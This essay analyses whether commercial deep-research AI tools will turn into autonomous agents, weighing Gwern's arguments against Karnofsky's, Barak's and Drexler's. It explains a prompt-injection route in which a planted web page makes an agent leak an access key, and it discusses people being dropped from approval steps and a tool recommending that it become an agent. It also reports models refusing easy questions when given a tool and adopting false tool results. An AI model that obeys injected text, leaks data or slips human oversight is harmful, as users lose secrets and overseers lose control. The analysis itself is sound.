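# Economic pressure on AI research tools to become autonomous agents

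## What AI research tools do and what counts as acting

AI research tools look up information for a person and write up what they find. The best known offer a mode that vendors call "deep research", in which a large language model (an AI system that reads and produces text) plans a search, reads many sources over several minutes or longer, and writes a report with citations. Google and OpenAI released early products of this kind in late 2024 and early 2025. Companies have since added other abilities, such as operating a web browser, placing orders and starting work on a schedule.

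These additions are relevant to an old dispute in AI safety. An *advisory system*, or "tool AI", gives people information or recommendations and leaves them to act. An *acting system*, or "agent AI", carries out steps itself to reach a goal someone gave it. Some people expect acting systems to win out commercially because waiting for humans slows a process down, while others expect advice to be enough for most purposes, and safer. Research products are a useful test case because they began close to the advisory end, yet even the earliest versions did a good deal on their own between receiving a question and answering it.

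### From request to report

Suppose someone wants to know how Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, will compare as businesses over the next five years. In ChatGPT, the user types the request and can add files or name particular websites. According to OpenAI's help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the product then proposes a research plan, which the user can edit before the research begins. It may also ask a clarifying question. Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial systems in *Characterizing Deep Research* and answered all such questions with some version of "go ahead", as many busy users probably do.

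The user can then leave while the tool works. At launch, a deep research run took 5 to 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). The tool notified the user when it finished, and a sidebar summarized its steps and sources. Users can now also interrupt a run to change its focus.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a deep research system works. The system keeps a research state, which holds the plan, the evidence so far and any intermediate notes. At each step it uses that state to pick one of five actions: plan, search, read, analyze or synthesize. It then adds the action's output to the state and repeats the cycle. In symbols, the action is *a*ₜ = π(*s*ₜ₋₁) and the new state is *s*ₜ = U(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ), where *o*ₜ is the output. After the last step the system writes the report from the final state. Searching and reading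 bring in material from outside, while the other three actions produce only internal working material.

Search agents can take many steps in a single run. Those in *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of how lengthy searches go wrong, made an average of 36.7 tool calls per run, including 25.8 searches and 10.9 page visits. The text those calls returned was about three times as long as the reasoning the researchers captured.

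Each result can change the tool's next step, which distinguishes this process from a long list of searches. OpenAI trained its first deep research model on browsing tasks by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says the model learned to search, click, scroll, interpret files and run calculations in Python. The model also learned to backtrack when a line of inquiry failed. Java and colleagues counted such changes of direction in the visible reasoning of three mid-2025 systems on 19 questions about scientific datasets. OpenAI's system backtracked and branched the most and had the best score for accuracy and completeness, 0.55 out of 1. Perplexity's system scored 0.41, although it consulted over 40 sources on average, compared with over 20 for OpenAI's. The sample is small, but the results suggest that responding to what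 a search finds matters more than the number of sources consulted.

The user ends up with a report with citations, a list of sources and a history of the activity. It is easy to underestimate how much the system decided along the way. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) gave the Microsoft and Alphabet request to two research agents, one built on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model, a total of 36 times. They used the companies' programming interfaces, so the commercial deep research products may behave differently. Some prompts asked for special attention to growth or to resilience without defining either, and neither agent asked what the word meant. In one resilience run, the Anthropic-based agent searched for "Microsoft Alphabet credit rating AAA Moody's S&P 2025", found Microsoft's top ratings and used them to judge the company's strength.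 The OpenAI-based agent looked instead at how exposed each company was to economic and advertising cycles. On growth, the agents' choices led to opposite answers. The four OpenAI-based reports that ranked the companies put Microsoft ahead, and the two Anthropic-based reports that did so put Alphabet ahead.

### Karnofsky's definition of tools and agents

The best-known version of the distinction between tools and agents comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky 2012), which Holden Karnofsky posted on the forum LessWrong on May 11, 2012. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, an organization that evaluates charities, and the essay explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Some later writing misdates the essay, including *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues against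 Karnofsky's view and gives the date as May 2013.

In Karnofsky's scheme, tools and agents both start by calculating which action *A* would maximize some parameter *P*, given an existing data set *D*. An agent then executes *A*, while a tool summarizes the calculation for a person, including what *A* is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably produce, and which other actions also score well.

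Google Maps is the main example of a tool. It scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can change the settings to get a different route, print the route or send it to a friend, but a person still has to do the driving. A self-driving car that ran the same calculation and then followed the route would be an agent.

The difference between a tool and an agent lies in what the program does with its results, not in how clever it is. Karnofsky pointed out that Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have displayed its candidate answers with their scores and left a person to respond. Wherever the calculation is a separate step in the code, a programmer can make the program either display the result or act on it. Karnofsky was hopeful that developers could therefore keep even very powerful systems in tool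 mode. But a company that already has a good tool also needs only to add code that acts on the results to turn it into an agent.

### Gathering information and changing things

A deep research run has features of both a tool and an agent. It resembles a tool in that it produces text a person may use or ignore. But to produce that text, the system works out which search would help most and runs it without asking anyone for approval first, many times over.

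Karnofsky had already responded to the objection that a tool might need to collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is already a kind of acting. He argued that a tool treats its data set *D* as fixed, though it might have a small set of safe, predetermined ways to collect more, such as queries to a Google service. If it needed other data, it would explain why and suggest how to get them. People could gradually stop reviewing these suggestions as the process proved reliable. Deep research products have already removed most of this review. *D* is nearly empty at the start, and the system chooses what to add.

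The word "agent" is too broad to separate tools that only do research from tools that take real-world action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses it for any software built around AI models that takes actions in an environment, and gives fetching information from a website as an example of an action. OpenAI also introduced deep research as an agent, but in the same announcement it distinguished the product's "asynchronous online investigation" from the "real-world action" of Operator, an earlier OpenAI product that controls a web browser.

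The distinction that matters for the dispute is between gathering actions and outside actions. A *gathering action* is a step taken only to get information, such as running a search, clicking a link or opening a file. An *outside action* changes something beyond the system's own workspace, such as by sending an email, buying something or editing a shared record. A standard deep research run contains dozens of gathering actions and no outside actions. OpenAI explicitly makes this distinction for connected apps such as Google Drive, where deep research may use read actions but not write actions.

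Technical restrictions are needed to keep gathering information separate from acting, because every request for a web page also sends a message to someone else's server. An attacker could hide instructions in a page that the system reads, which is known as prompt injection. The system might then copy something private from the conversation, such as an access key, into the address of the next page it requests, and the attacker could collect it from that request. OpenAI's system card describes this risk and says the company does not let deep research construct arbitrary web addresses for this reason. The model's Python tool also has no internet access. Gathering information is harmless to the outside world only as long as restrictions like these work.

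### Three questions and a five-step scale

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice of grading automation back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues have five levels for AI agents, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the lowest level, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At the highest, the user can only watch and, in an emergency, switch the agent off.

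Feng and colleagues put Google's Gemini Deep Research on level 3 and Operator on level 2 because their ranking measures how closely the user is involved, and Operator's user can take over the work at any point. The ranking doesn't measure what the system can change. Operator, as Silicon UK's *OpenAI Launches Research Analysis AI Agent* describes it, can help book flights and even complete purchases, while deep research only writes. Feng and colleagues treat what a system can change as a separate property. Their example is an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but has only a calculator, so it is highly autonomous and can do almost nothing.

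To place a research product, then, one has to ask several things about it.

Google Maps computes a route in a fixed way to a destination the user sets. In deep research, the user may edit the plan, but the system picks the searches, the sources and, as the Microsoft and Alphabet comparison showed, often the standard of judgment. The search log shows only some of these choices. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) compares pairs of runs whose tasks differed in a single fact about the user. The systems made similar search and reading requests for both users but gave them different recommendations. On a scale where 1 means that the two runs fully diverged in the expected direction, the requests scored 0.15 and the final recommendations 0.83.

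*Does anything outside change?* This question separates gathering actions from outside actions, and it is the closest match to Karnofsky's second step.

A person starts an ordinary deep research run by asking for it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scale on which an AI "consultant" may do substantial work, but only when a human invokes it. If a schedule or an incoming email can start the work, nobody has to be present or even remember having asked for it.

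The answers combine into a five-step scale, in an order that will be familiar to people who automate things for a living. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator explained that people automating office computers first write a program that answers a question, then give it the power to act once it answers reliably, and often end up leaving it running in the background with as little human input as possible.

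| Step | Who chooses the steps | What changes outside | Who starts the run | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report only | The system, within a plan the user can edit | Nothing | The user | You ask which commuter bike to buy and get a cited comparison. |
| 2. Browsing with clicks and logins | The system, inside websites and accounts the user opens to it | Nothing intended | The user | It signs in to your electricity account and works out from old bills why your costs rose. |
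| 3. Outside actions with approval | The system, but a person must agree to the consequential ones | Orders, messages, bookings | The user | It fills an online grocery cart from a photo of your shopping list and stops before paying. |
| 4. Scheduled or event-triggered runs | The system, under standing instructions | Whatever the user allowed in advance, possibly nothing | A clock or an event | Every Monday it looks for new apartments in your price range and gives you a list. |
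| 5. Always-on agents | The system, including which tasks to take up | Whatever the user allowed in advance | The system or the user | While you prepare to move, it keeps track of the arrangements for weeks and contacts the moving company when a date slips. |

Step 3 falls on both sides of Karnofsky's boundary between tool and agent. The software calculates an action and shows it to a person, as a tool does, then executes it once the person agrees, as an agent does. The point where the software must stop and ask is an *approval step*, and the person who decides is the *human in the loop*. How long the software waits and how carefully the person decides matter a good deal to both sides of the dispute.

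The scale is a simplification, and real products do not always follow its order. Step 2 is the least clear-cut, because clicking through a website while logged in can mark a message as read or accept new terms of service, even if nobody intended it. The weekly apartment list, a step 4 product, starts by itself but changes nothing for anyone else, so it is more autonomous than the grocery order in one respect and less in another. For a product like that, the separate answers to the three questions are more informative than the step number.

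## The case that AI that acts will displace AI that only advises

The economic case against relying on tool AI is nearly as old as Karnofsky's essay. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013) surveyed proposals for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do most of the tasks a human mind can. One proposal was to build an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought oracles might be a useful stepping stone but doubted they would stay that way for long. Owners could fairly easily turn an oracle into a system that acts, and some would always have a reason to, because a system that doesn't wait for people gets more done.

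Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed to fields where computers were already moving from advising to acting. Trading algorithms decided within fractions of a second, and some missile defense systems gave their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. The US military hoped to move the operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop", where a person orders each attack, to "on the loop", where a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected the same shift in any field that combines high stakes, opponents and a need for speed. They also cited the economist James Miller's point that someone who is dying or losing a war might release a dangerous AI because even a small chance of rescue is better than none.

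The prospect that *somebody* will remove the human is enough to worry a safety researcher, since a single dangerous system could do great harm, but it doesn't imply that most buyers will prefer systems that act. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern defends the stronger claim that most buyers will in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since revised), arguing that people slow down the processes they take part in and that the ability to act also makes a system better at working out answers. Stuart Armstrong argues separately in *Tools want to become agents* that a powerful tool asked for the best plan might recommend turning itself into an agent.

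### How a human step limits speed

Gwern's first reason is based on Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented in 1967 as a limit on how much faster a computer can get when engineers improve only part of it. The same limit applies to people working with machines.

Suppose a job takes one unit of time. People account for a share *h* of it, and the machine accounts for the remaining 1 − *h*. If the machine becomes *s* times faster and the people do not, the job now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*. The whole job is therefore faster by a factor of

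1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

As *s* grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks toward zero, so the speedup approaches its upper limit of 1/*h*. If people take half of the time, improving the machine can at most double the speed, and if they take a tenth, it can increase the speed at most tenfold.

A research job might take nine hours of machine work and one hour of human work, in which a person sets the question, checks the result and acts on it. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, its nine hours shrink to about five minutes, but the human work still takes an hour. The whole job is then about 9.2 times faster, close to the limit of 10 set by the hour of human work. The human share of the time rises from 10% to about 92%.

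| Machine speed | Machine time | Human time | Human share | Further speedup from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 hours | 1 hour | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 54 minutes | 1 hour | 53% | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 5.4 minutes | 1 hour | 92% | 12 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 32 seconds | 1 hour | 99% | 112 times |

The last column matters most for the dispute. At the original speed, removing the person would raise output by only 11%, which would hardly justify any loss of quality. (Gwern says that eliminating a 10% step gains at most 10%, which is slightly too low, because cutting the time by 10% raises output per hour by 11%.) Once the machine is 100 times faster, removing the person makes the job a further 12 times faster. In general, removing the person multiplies speed by 1 + *hs*/(1 − *h*), so the extra gain grows in direct proportion to the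 machine's speed. A company that is sensible to keep a reviewer today could therefore have a strong reason to drop that reviewer a few generations of AI later.

The calculation treats the human hour as fixed. In practice a person can do other things while the machine works, and a company can run many jobs at once, so a slow human step doesn't have to leave anyone idle. But if every job needs an hour of somebody's attention, ten people can finish only ten jobs an hour, however many machines they have. To get past that limit without removing people, a company has to reduce the attention each job needs, for example by having people check only a sample of the results. Faster machines can increase that attention by giving people more to read. The nine-to-one split is also invented, and real research tasks may have a very different *h*. The slowest step may even be one that neither the person nor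 the AI controls, such as waiting for a delivery or a laboratory result.

### Trading, chess and other precedents

High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, is Gwern's clearest example of people being removed from decisions because they are too slow. If human oversight accounts for half of the delay in a trading decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the firm's speed, and faster rivals will take its profits. But when trades happen this fast, people may not understand a fault in time to stop it. In August 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour.

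The example still holds, since nobody approves high-frequency trades one by one, but it is weaker evidence about research. A commenter under Armstrong's post pointed out that high-frequency programs repeat fairly simple instructions and are mostly just fast. People still design the strategies and set the limits. Speed also matters less in research, since someone who gets a report on commuter bikes ten minutes late loses almost nothing, while a trader who is a millisecond late may lose the whole trade.

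Gwern's other main example is "advanced chess", in which human players use chess programs during the game. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, the programs did most of the playing, but people, including some who weren't grandmasters, still helped considerably by choosing among the suggested moves. Around 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. Since then, people have mainly contributed by preparing openings.

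A human reviewer who corrects an AI's mistakes can also introduce errors, and can start to do net harm as the AI improves. Suppose a reviewer catches half of an AI's mistakes but spoils one in a hundred of its good decisions. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer fixes 5 decisions out of every 100 and spoils 0.9. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the reviewer fixes 0.5 and spoils 0.99. The reviewer does net harm once the AI's error rate falls below about 2%, even without getting any worse at the job. People who get out of practice, whom Gwern compares to drivers who follow GPS directions, catch fewer mistakes, so they start to do net harm at a higher AI error rate.

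Chess programs have only become stronger since, so this example holds too. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and players can easily repeat it thousands of times, so it is easy to find out when human input has stopped helping. Few research questions have such a clear measure of success. The arithmetic above also counts every mistake equally, but a reviewer who prevents one disaster may do more good than harm even if they introduce many small errors.

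Aviation fits Gwern's argument less well. Gwern doubts that human pilots still make flying safer overall, given how many accidents result from human error. But competition between passenger airlines has not stopped them from putting two pilots in the cockpit, decades after autopilots took over much of the flying.

People can also stay in a process while doing little in it. Gwern describes signs that heavy workloads were turning US drone operators into rubber stamps. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of a robot that detects snipers and points them out to soldiers. If the soldiers have come to trust it, they are in effect carrying out its orders, and arming it would only remove a formality. Counting approval steps is therefore not enough to show how much control people have.

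### From faster to dominant

A faster product will displace a slower one only if at least three other conditions hold: buyers must want the outcome and not just the advice, rivals must copy the first company to offer it, and those who hold out must lose by doing so.

Gwern is most emphatic about what buyers want, writing that autonomous agents "are what we and the free market want" and that everything else is a substitute. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to be at the destination, preferably without driving. A person who asks for a list of apartments presumably wants an apartment, and a product that also books the viewings saves them some work. This argument is convincing when the report is only a means to an end, but less so when the buyer wants to understand something or when the decision is the part they least want to give up.

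The second step has good support. As Karnofsky's scheme implies, a tool is easy to turn into an agent, so rivals should be able to follow quickly, and they have announced that they want to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the move toward agents to business sense, user demand and excited investors. It quotes a January 2025 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and notes that Microsoft devoted its 2025 developer conference to the "age of AI agents". Such statements are good evidence of companies' plans, but only weak evidence of what customers would choose.

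Some observers thought the matter was almost settled even earlier. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion held eleven years after Karnofsky's essay, one participant credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI. But the participant judged that Gwern's prediction "seems to be winning out", because developers were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could. This describes only what developers were building, and Gwern's prediction also requires advisory products to lose out to agents.

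People who keep using AI that only advises lose out only if they compete with people whose AI acts. A slow trading firm loses money directly to faster ones, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected arms races in such fields, with each side giving AI more control because the other side had. Most people who use a research tool don't compete this way. Someone who prefers to read a report and book their own vacation is no worse off if a neighbor's agent books one without asking. The pressure is greater on vendors, who could lose customers to a rival whose product both researches and acts, and on professionals who sell their research by the hour.

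Gwern argues that people will systematically prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". Regulation, unusual situations, fear of rare disasters and the possibility that many copies will fail in the same way could all slow or stop adoption, but Gwern expects the pressure to remain.

How much worse counts as "considerably" depends on what a failure costs. In the example above, with the machine 100 times faster, the process without a person completes 12 times as many jobs. Suppose the supervised process never fails and the unsupervised one fails 5% of the time. If a failure only wastes the job, the unsupervised process still earns much more per hour. But if each failure costs more than about 17 times what a success brings in, the supervised process earns more. The agent is therefore the better choice for ordering a carton of milk, but probably not for wiring a house payment. So the condition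 could keep people involved in some tasks for a long time while they disappear from others. It also makes the general argument hard to refute, because a defender can attribute any delay in adoption to agents not being good enough yet.

### Acting as a way to find better answers

Advisory systems leave the last step to a person, which makes them slower and less convenient than agents. Gwern's second argument is that they would also be less intelligent, and so worse at finding the answer.

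The main reason is that a system learns faster when it can choose what to look at next, because some information is much more useful than other information. Suppose a system has to find a cutoff between 0 and 1, such as the dose at which a drug begins to work, and each test reveals only whether one point lies above or below the cutoff. If the test points arrive at random, the system needs on the order of 1,000 tests to locate the cutoff to within 0.001. If it can choose the points, it can test the middle of the remaining range each time and needs only about 10, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. In general, the number of tests needed for a precision of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). Gwern cites results of this kind from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system picks the examples it learns from.

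Another of Gwern's examples is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman level, partly because it could explore positions absent from those games. A system that learns only from a fixed collection has gaps where the people who made the collection had no reason to explore.

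Gwern uses "action" very broadly, to include choosing which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, which data to train on and how to design the next network. These choices make systems harder to build and can require much more computing power, but Gwern expects them to be worth it on hard problems. Almost none of them act on the outside world. AlphaGo's practice games, for example, changed nothing beyond its own computers. Much of the second argument is therefore compatible with a system that only advises people, as long as the system can choose how to reach its advice.

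Gwern also offers a short proof. An acting system can always choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it behaves like an advisory system. Let *T* be the set of behaviors open to the advisory system, *A* the larger set open to the acting system, and *V* a measure of how well a behavior performs. Since *A* contains everything in *T*,

max *V* over *A* ≥ max *V* over *T*.

The best acting system is therefore at least as good as the best advisory system, and better whenever some action helps. This is true of the best possible behaviors, but real systems have to learn theirs, so Gwern adds two assumptions. The system must have enough data to learn to stop acting where acting doesn't help, and it must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration where acting does help.

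*When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) in effect tested the first assumption. It gave six language models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun, with and without access to a related but unnecessary tool, such as a lookup service for astronomical data. The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, even though it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. It could identify an anemometer when it had no tool, but with a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

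Two of the six models hardly changed. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, lost about one percentage point, and Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI answered every question correctly with the tool. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope brought Flash-Lite back up to 64.4%, although such instructions also made models less likely to use tools they needed. The assumption evidently fails for some models, but the failure looks like a training fault that developers can fix, not a lasting effect of having more options.

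Other experiments show models using tools too readily. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), leading models called a tool about 20% of the time when every available tool was irrelevant, and open models did so up to 37.5% of the time. Telling a model to use tools less is a crude remedy. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), such instructions reduced useful and useless calls alike, and accuracy suffered most on the hard tasks. Models can also rely too much on what tools return, so looking things up helps only if they can tell which results to ignore. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), 14 models given plausible but false results adopted 68.0% of the false web search results, sometimes in place of correct answers they had given without tools.

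### What wider tools add to research

Research products offer a more direct test of the second argument. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined deep research with Operator's browser control. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), it scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. That was 17.4 percentage points more than deep research scored.

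We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the wider set of tools, because ChatGPT agent also ran on a new model. Its tools were a visual browser, a text browser, a terminal for running commands and access to connected apps. The same announcement includes one result with the model held fixed. On SpreadsheetBench, a test of editing spreadsheets, ChatGPT agent scored 35.3%, and 45.5% when it could edit the files directly. However, spreadsheet editing isn't research, and the files were in the agent's own workspace.

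Cleaner comparisons appeared in 2026. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports a test of two models with and without the ability to write code that filters search results before the model reads them. With filtering, Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp rose from 45.3% to 61.6%, and Sonnet 4.6's rose from 33.3% to 46.6%. On DeepsearchQA, where the model has to find all of a question's many correct answers, each model gained about seven points. The models also read 24% less text on average across the two benchmarks.

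OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many vendors' models, tested models while changing only how they searched. Its *BrowseComp* page, in a snapshot from November 2026, gives results for models that could read search excerpts but not open pages or run code. Claude Opus 5 answered 35.8% of the questions correctly with one round of searching, 66.5% with up to 5 rounds, and 89.0% with up to 25. The average cost per question rose from $0.14 to $0.99.

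| Test on BrowseComp | Same model? | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, deep research and ChatGPT agent | No | 51.5% | 68.9% | New model, visual browser, terminal, connected apps |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | Yes | 45.3% | 61.6% | Code to filter search results |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 33.3% | 46.6% | Code to filter search results |
| OpenRouter, Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 35.8% | 89.0% | Up to 25 rounds of searching instead of 1 |
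| OpenRouter, GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 46.3% | 82.4% | Up to 25 rounds of searching instead of 1 |

Freedom to search can even make up for a weaker model. With 25 rounds, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 77.0% at less than 8 cents a question, beating Claude Opus 5, which had 5 rounds and cost 51 cents a question. DeepSeek's score comes from only 100 questions, but the gap is over 10 points. The result roughly fits Gwern's second argument, since the model that could choose more of its own steps did better. However, BrowseComp exaggerates the effect for everyday use, because its questions are designed to need more than one search. More searching is unlikely to help with a simple question, such as what the capital of Australia is.

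All of these gains came from actions that gather information or from work inside the system's own workspace. ChatGPT agent could take outside actions, but buying something or sending an email would not have helped it answer a BrowseComp question. The same is true of other high scores. Anthropic tells developers to use web search, page fetching and code execution to reproduce its published results on search tasks. By mid-2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 85.9% with search, browsing and Python, according to Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard.

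Outside actions could improve some answers. A system might phone a store to ask whether an item is in stock, email a scientist for unpublished data or order a laboratory test. These benchmarks can't measure this because their answers are already on the web. So the evidence supports the second argument when it is applied to gathering actions, but doesn't test it for outside actions. A company could get all the gains in the table without letting its product change anything for anyone else.

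Gathering information and acting on it are hard to separate because they often require the same controls. *Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that search engines and simple page requests miss whatever a website displays only after someone clicks a button or fills in a form. Train fares for a particular date are one example. The paper's research agent therefore has tools to search, visit, click and fill. The last two let it look up a fare, but a person also buys the ticket by clicking and filling in forms. OpenAI gave a similar reason for combining its products, which was that deep research could neither interact with websites to refine its results nor reach pages behind a login. A company trying to produce better reports can thus end up building most of what an agent needs to take outside actions, even if its customers only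 asked for reports.

### Four predictions

Gwern gives no dates, and almost any delay can be explained away by the condition about agents being considerably worse. But if the argument applies to research products, we should see four things since early 2025, when these products were new and had little ability to act.

If AI that acts will displace AI that only advises, companies should have added outside actions, scheduled tasks and always-on agents to products that began as report writers, and kept them. Better search or more browsing would not support the prediction, because advisory products benefit from those too. It would count against the prediction if companies repeatedly withdrew the agent features, especially for lack of interest rather than to replace them with something more capable.

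If this argument is right, users and spending should have shifted toward AI that acts once companies released it. A launch is weak evidence of demand, because a company can release a feature that few people want. Stronger evidence would be that people whose subscription includes both kinds regularly choose the one that acts, or that customers pay extra for it.

If Gwern is right, advice-only products should also have lost ground. This prediction is the hardest for Gwern's side to satisfy. If agents take on new work while people request as many reports as ever, agents have not displaced advisory systems. Falling use of reports would support Gwern, but only if people moved to agents rather than to ordinary chatbots that had become good enough at research.

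Finally, if Gwern is right, AI products should have loosened their approval steps as AI became faster and more reliable. As of July 2025, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent to ask before making a purchase and to refuse bank transfers, and it required users to watch while the agent sent an email. Later products should ask less often than that, let users approve whole categories of action in advance, or get consent from people who barely look at what they are approving.

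## The case that AI that only advises will keep its place

Most defenders of advisory AI expect agents to exist, but argue that tools will stay valuable alongside them or that society would be safer if it relied on tools. This position is easier to defend than denying Gwern's argument outright, but they still have to explain what would stop companies from turning a useful tool into an agent.

### Karnofsky on the value of an answer

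In 2011, a year before his essay on the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky set out the commercial side of the argument in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who considered AGI a grave danger. They discussed an imaginary AGI that, like Google Maps, would recommend actions and leave people to carry them out (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

Karnofsky expected AGI to only advise because nearly all software already worked this way, making predictions and suggestions for people to examine. Such software was easy to build and "most useful to and safe for humans". People would not connect it to something that could act until they were very confident that this was safe. For example, Karnofsky thought that hooking Google Maps up to one's car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

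The car example is out of date, since companies such as Waymo now sell rides in cars that choose a route and drive it. In 2012, a commenter under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong post that reprints part of the essay, pointed out that people already used agents, such as scripts that check on servers and send emails, and a robot that cleaned the commenter's living room. But Karnofsky's condition about confidence fits driverless cars fairly well, because their developers spent years testing them with a person behind the wheel. On this reading, software remains a tool only until people trust it to act as an agent.

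Karnofsky's point that most of the value can lie in the answer itself has held up better. If an AI finds a cure for a disease, knowing the cure is most of the benefit, and people can do the rest. The same can be true of smaller questions. Suppose a decision takes a person nine hours of research and one hour of checking and acting. A tool that does only the research saves nine of those ten hours, which is 90% of the benefit of an agent that does everything.

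In the argument about speed, Gwern compares the same two products by how many decisions they allow per hour of human time. The tool allows one, while the agent has no such limit. Both calculations are correct, but they suit different customers. Someone choosing a school for their child makes one decision and cares about the hours saved, while a company that makes thousands of similar purchases cares about decisions per hour.

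Tallinn replied that if several groups had such systems, competition would put each under enormous pressure to reduce the time its system spent waiting for the next human instruction. Karnofsky agreed but didn't think it mattered much, because the first group to switch on an AGI could probably win before any contest developed. That answer doesn't apply to research products, because several companies sell products of similar quality. The 2012 essay also considers a race in which someone builds an agent to get ahead, and recommends security measures to stop such people. Karnofsky therefore explained why a careful person would prefer a tool, but not how careful companies would keep their customers if rivals were less careful.

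### Barak's "intelligence forklift"

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak separates a system's intelligence from its ability to act by comparing a large language model to a forklift. Barak is much weaker than Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300-kilogram yoke, but he and a forklift together are stronger than she is. He argues that a large language model can similarly lend its intelligence to any agent, human or artificial, without being an agent itself.

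This argument relies on how developers divide computing power between two stages of training. They first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous fixed collection, then adapt it to hold conversations or carry out tasks. Barak put the first stage at 99.9% of the computation behind a hypothetical stock-trading agent built on GPT-4. Learning by acting couldn't replace that stage, because training involves trillions of small adjustments and a model can't take an action and wait for a reward before each one. If intelligence grows with computation, as Barak assumes, nearly all of an agent's intelligence comes from training on fixed data.

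When someone raised Gwern's essay, Barak replied that the question of tools and agents is "not so much about competition but specialization". In Barak's view, large models trained on static data do the hard intellectual work, and developers build agents around them for the jobs that need agents. Barak also conceded most of Gwern's economic case, agreeing that agents are useful, that people will build them, and that humans don't always have to be in the loop. Barak doesn't claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits.

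The 99.9% figure describes models from 2023. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning, including for OpenAI's first deep research model, so the share is probably lower now. More importantly, the share of computation doesn't measure commercial value. Barak himself says a light "adapter" turned the underlying model into a useful chatbot, so a small amount of extra training can determine what customers get. Another commenter objected that competition pushes developers to turn such models into agents, and the forklift argument doesn't rule this out.

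Specialization suggests one way advisory products could survive. If the same expensive model can power a report writer, a browsing agent and a scheduled assistant, a company can keep offering reports at little extra cost, and its agents can use the same research system to look things up. When agents use it, though, the reports would often go to another program, so advisory AI would still exist but would no longer keep a person involved.

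### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler proposes a model of advanced AI that he calls "comprehensive AI services". It describes a growing collection of services that each do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, as an alternative to one general agent. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection could therefore become as capable as an AGI without any single system that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals.

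Drexler argues that customers pay for what an AI does for them, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem. Economic and military competition create a need for these services but do not, by themselves, create a need for a general agent with its own agenda. If a set of services can do everything such an agent could, he says, the agent offers "no compelling value" to justify its extra risk.

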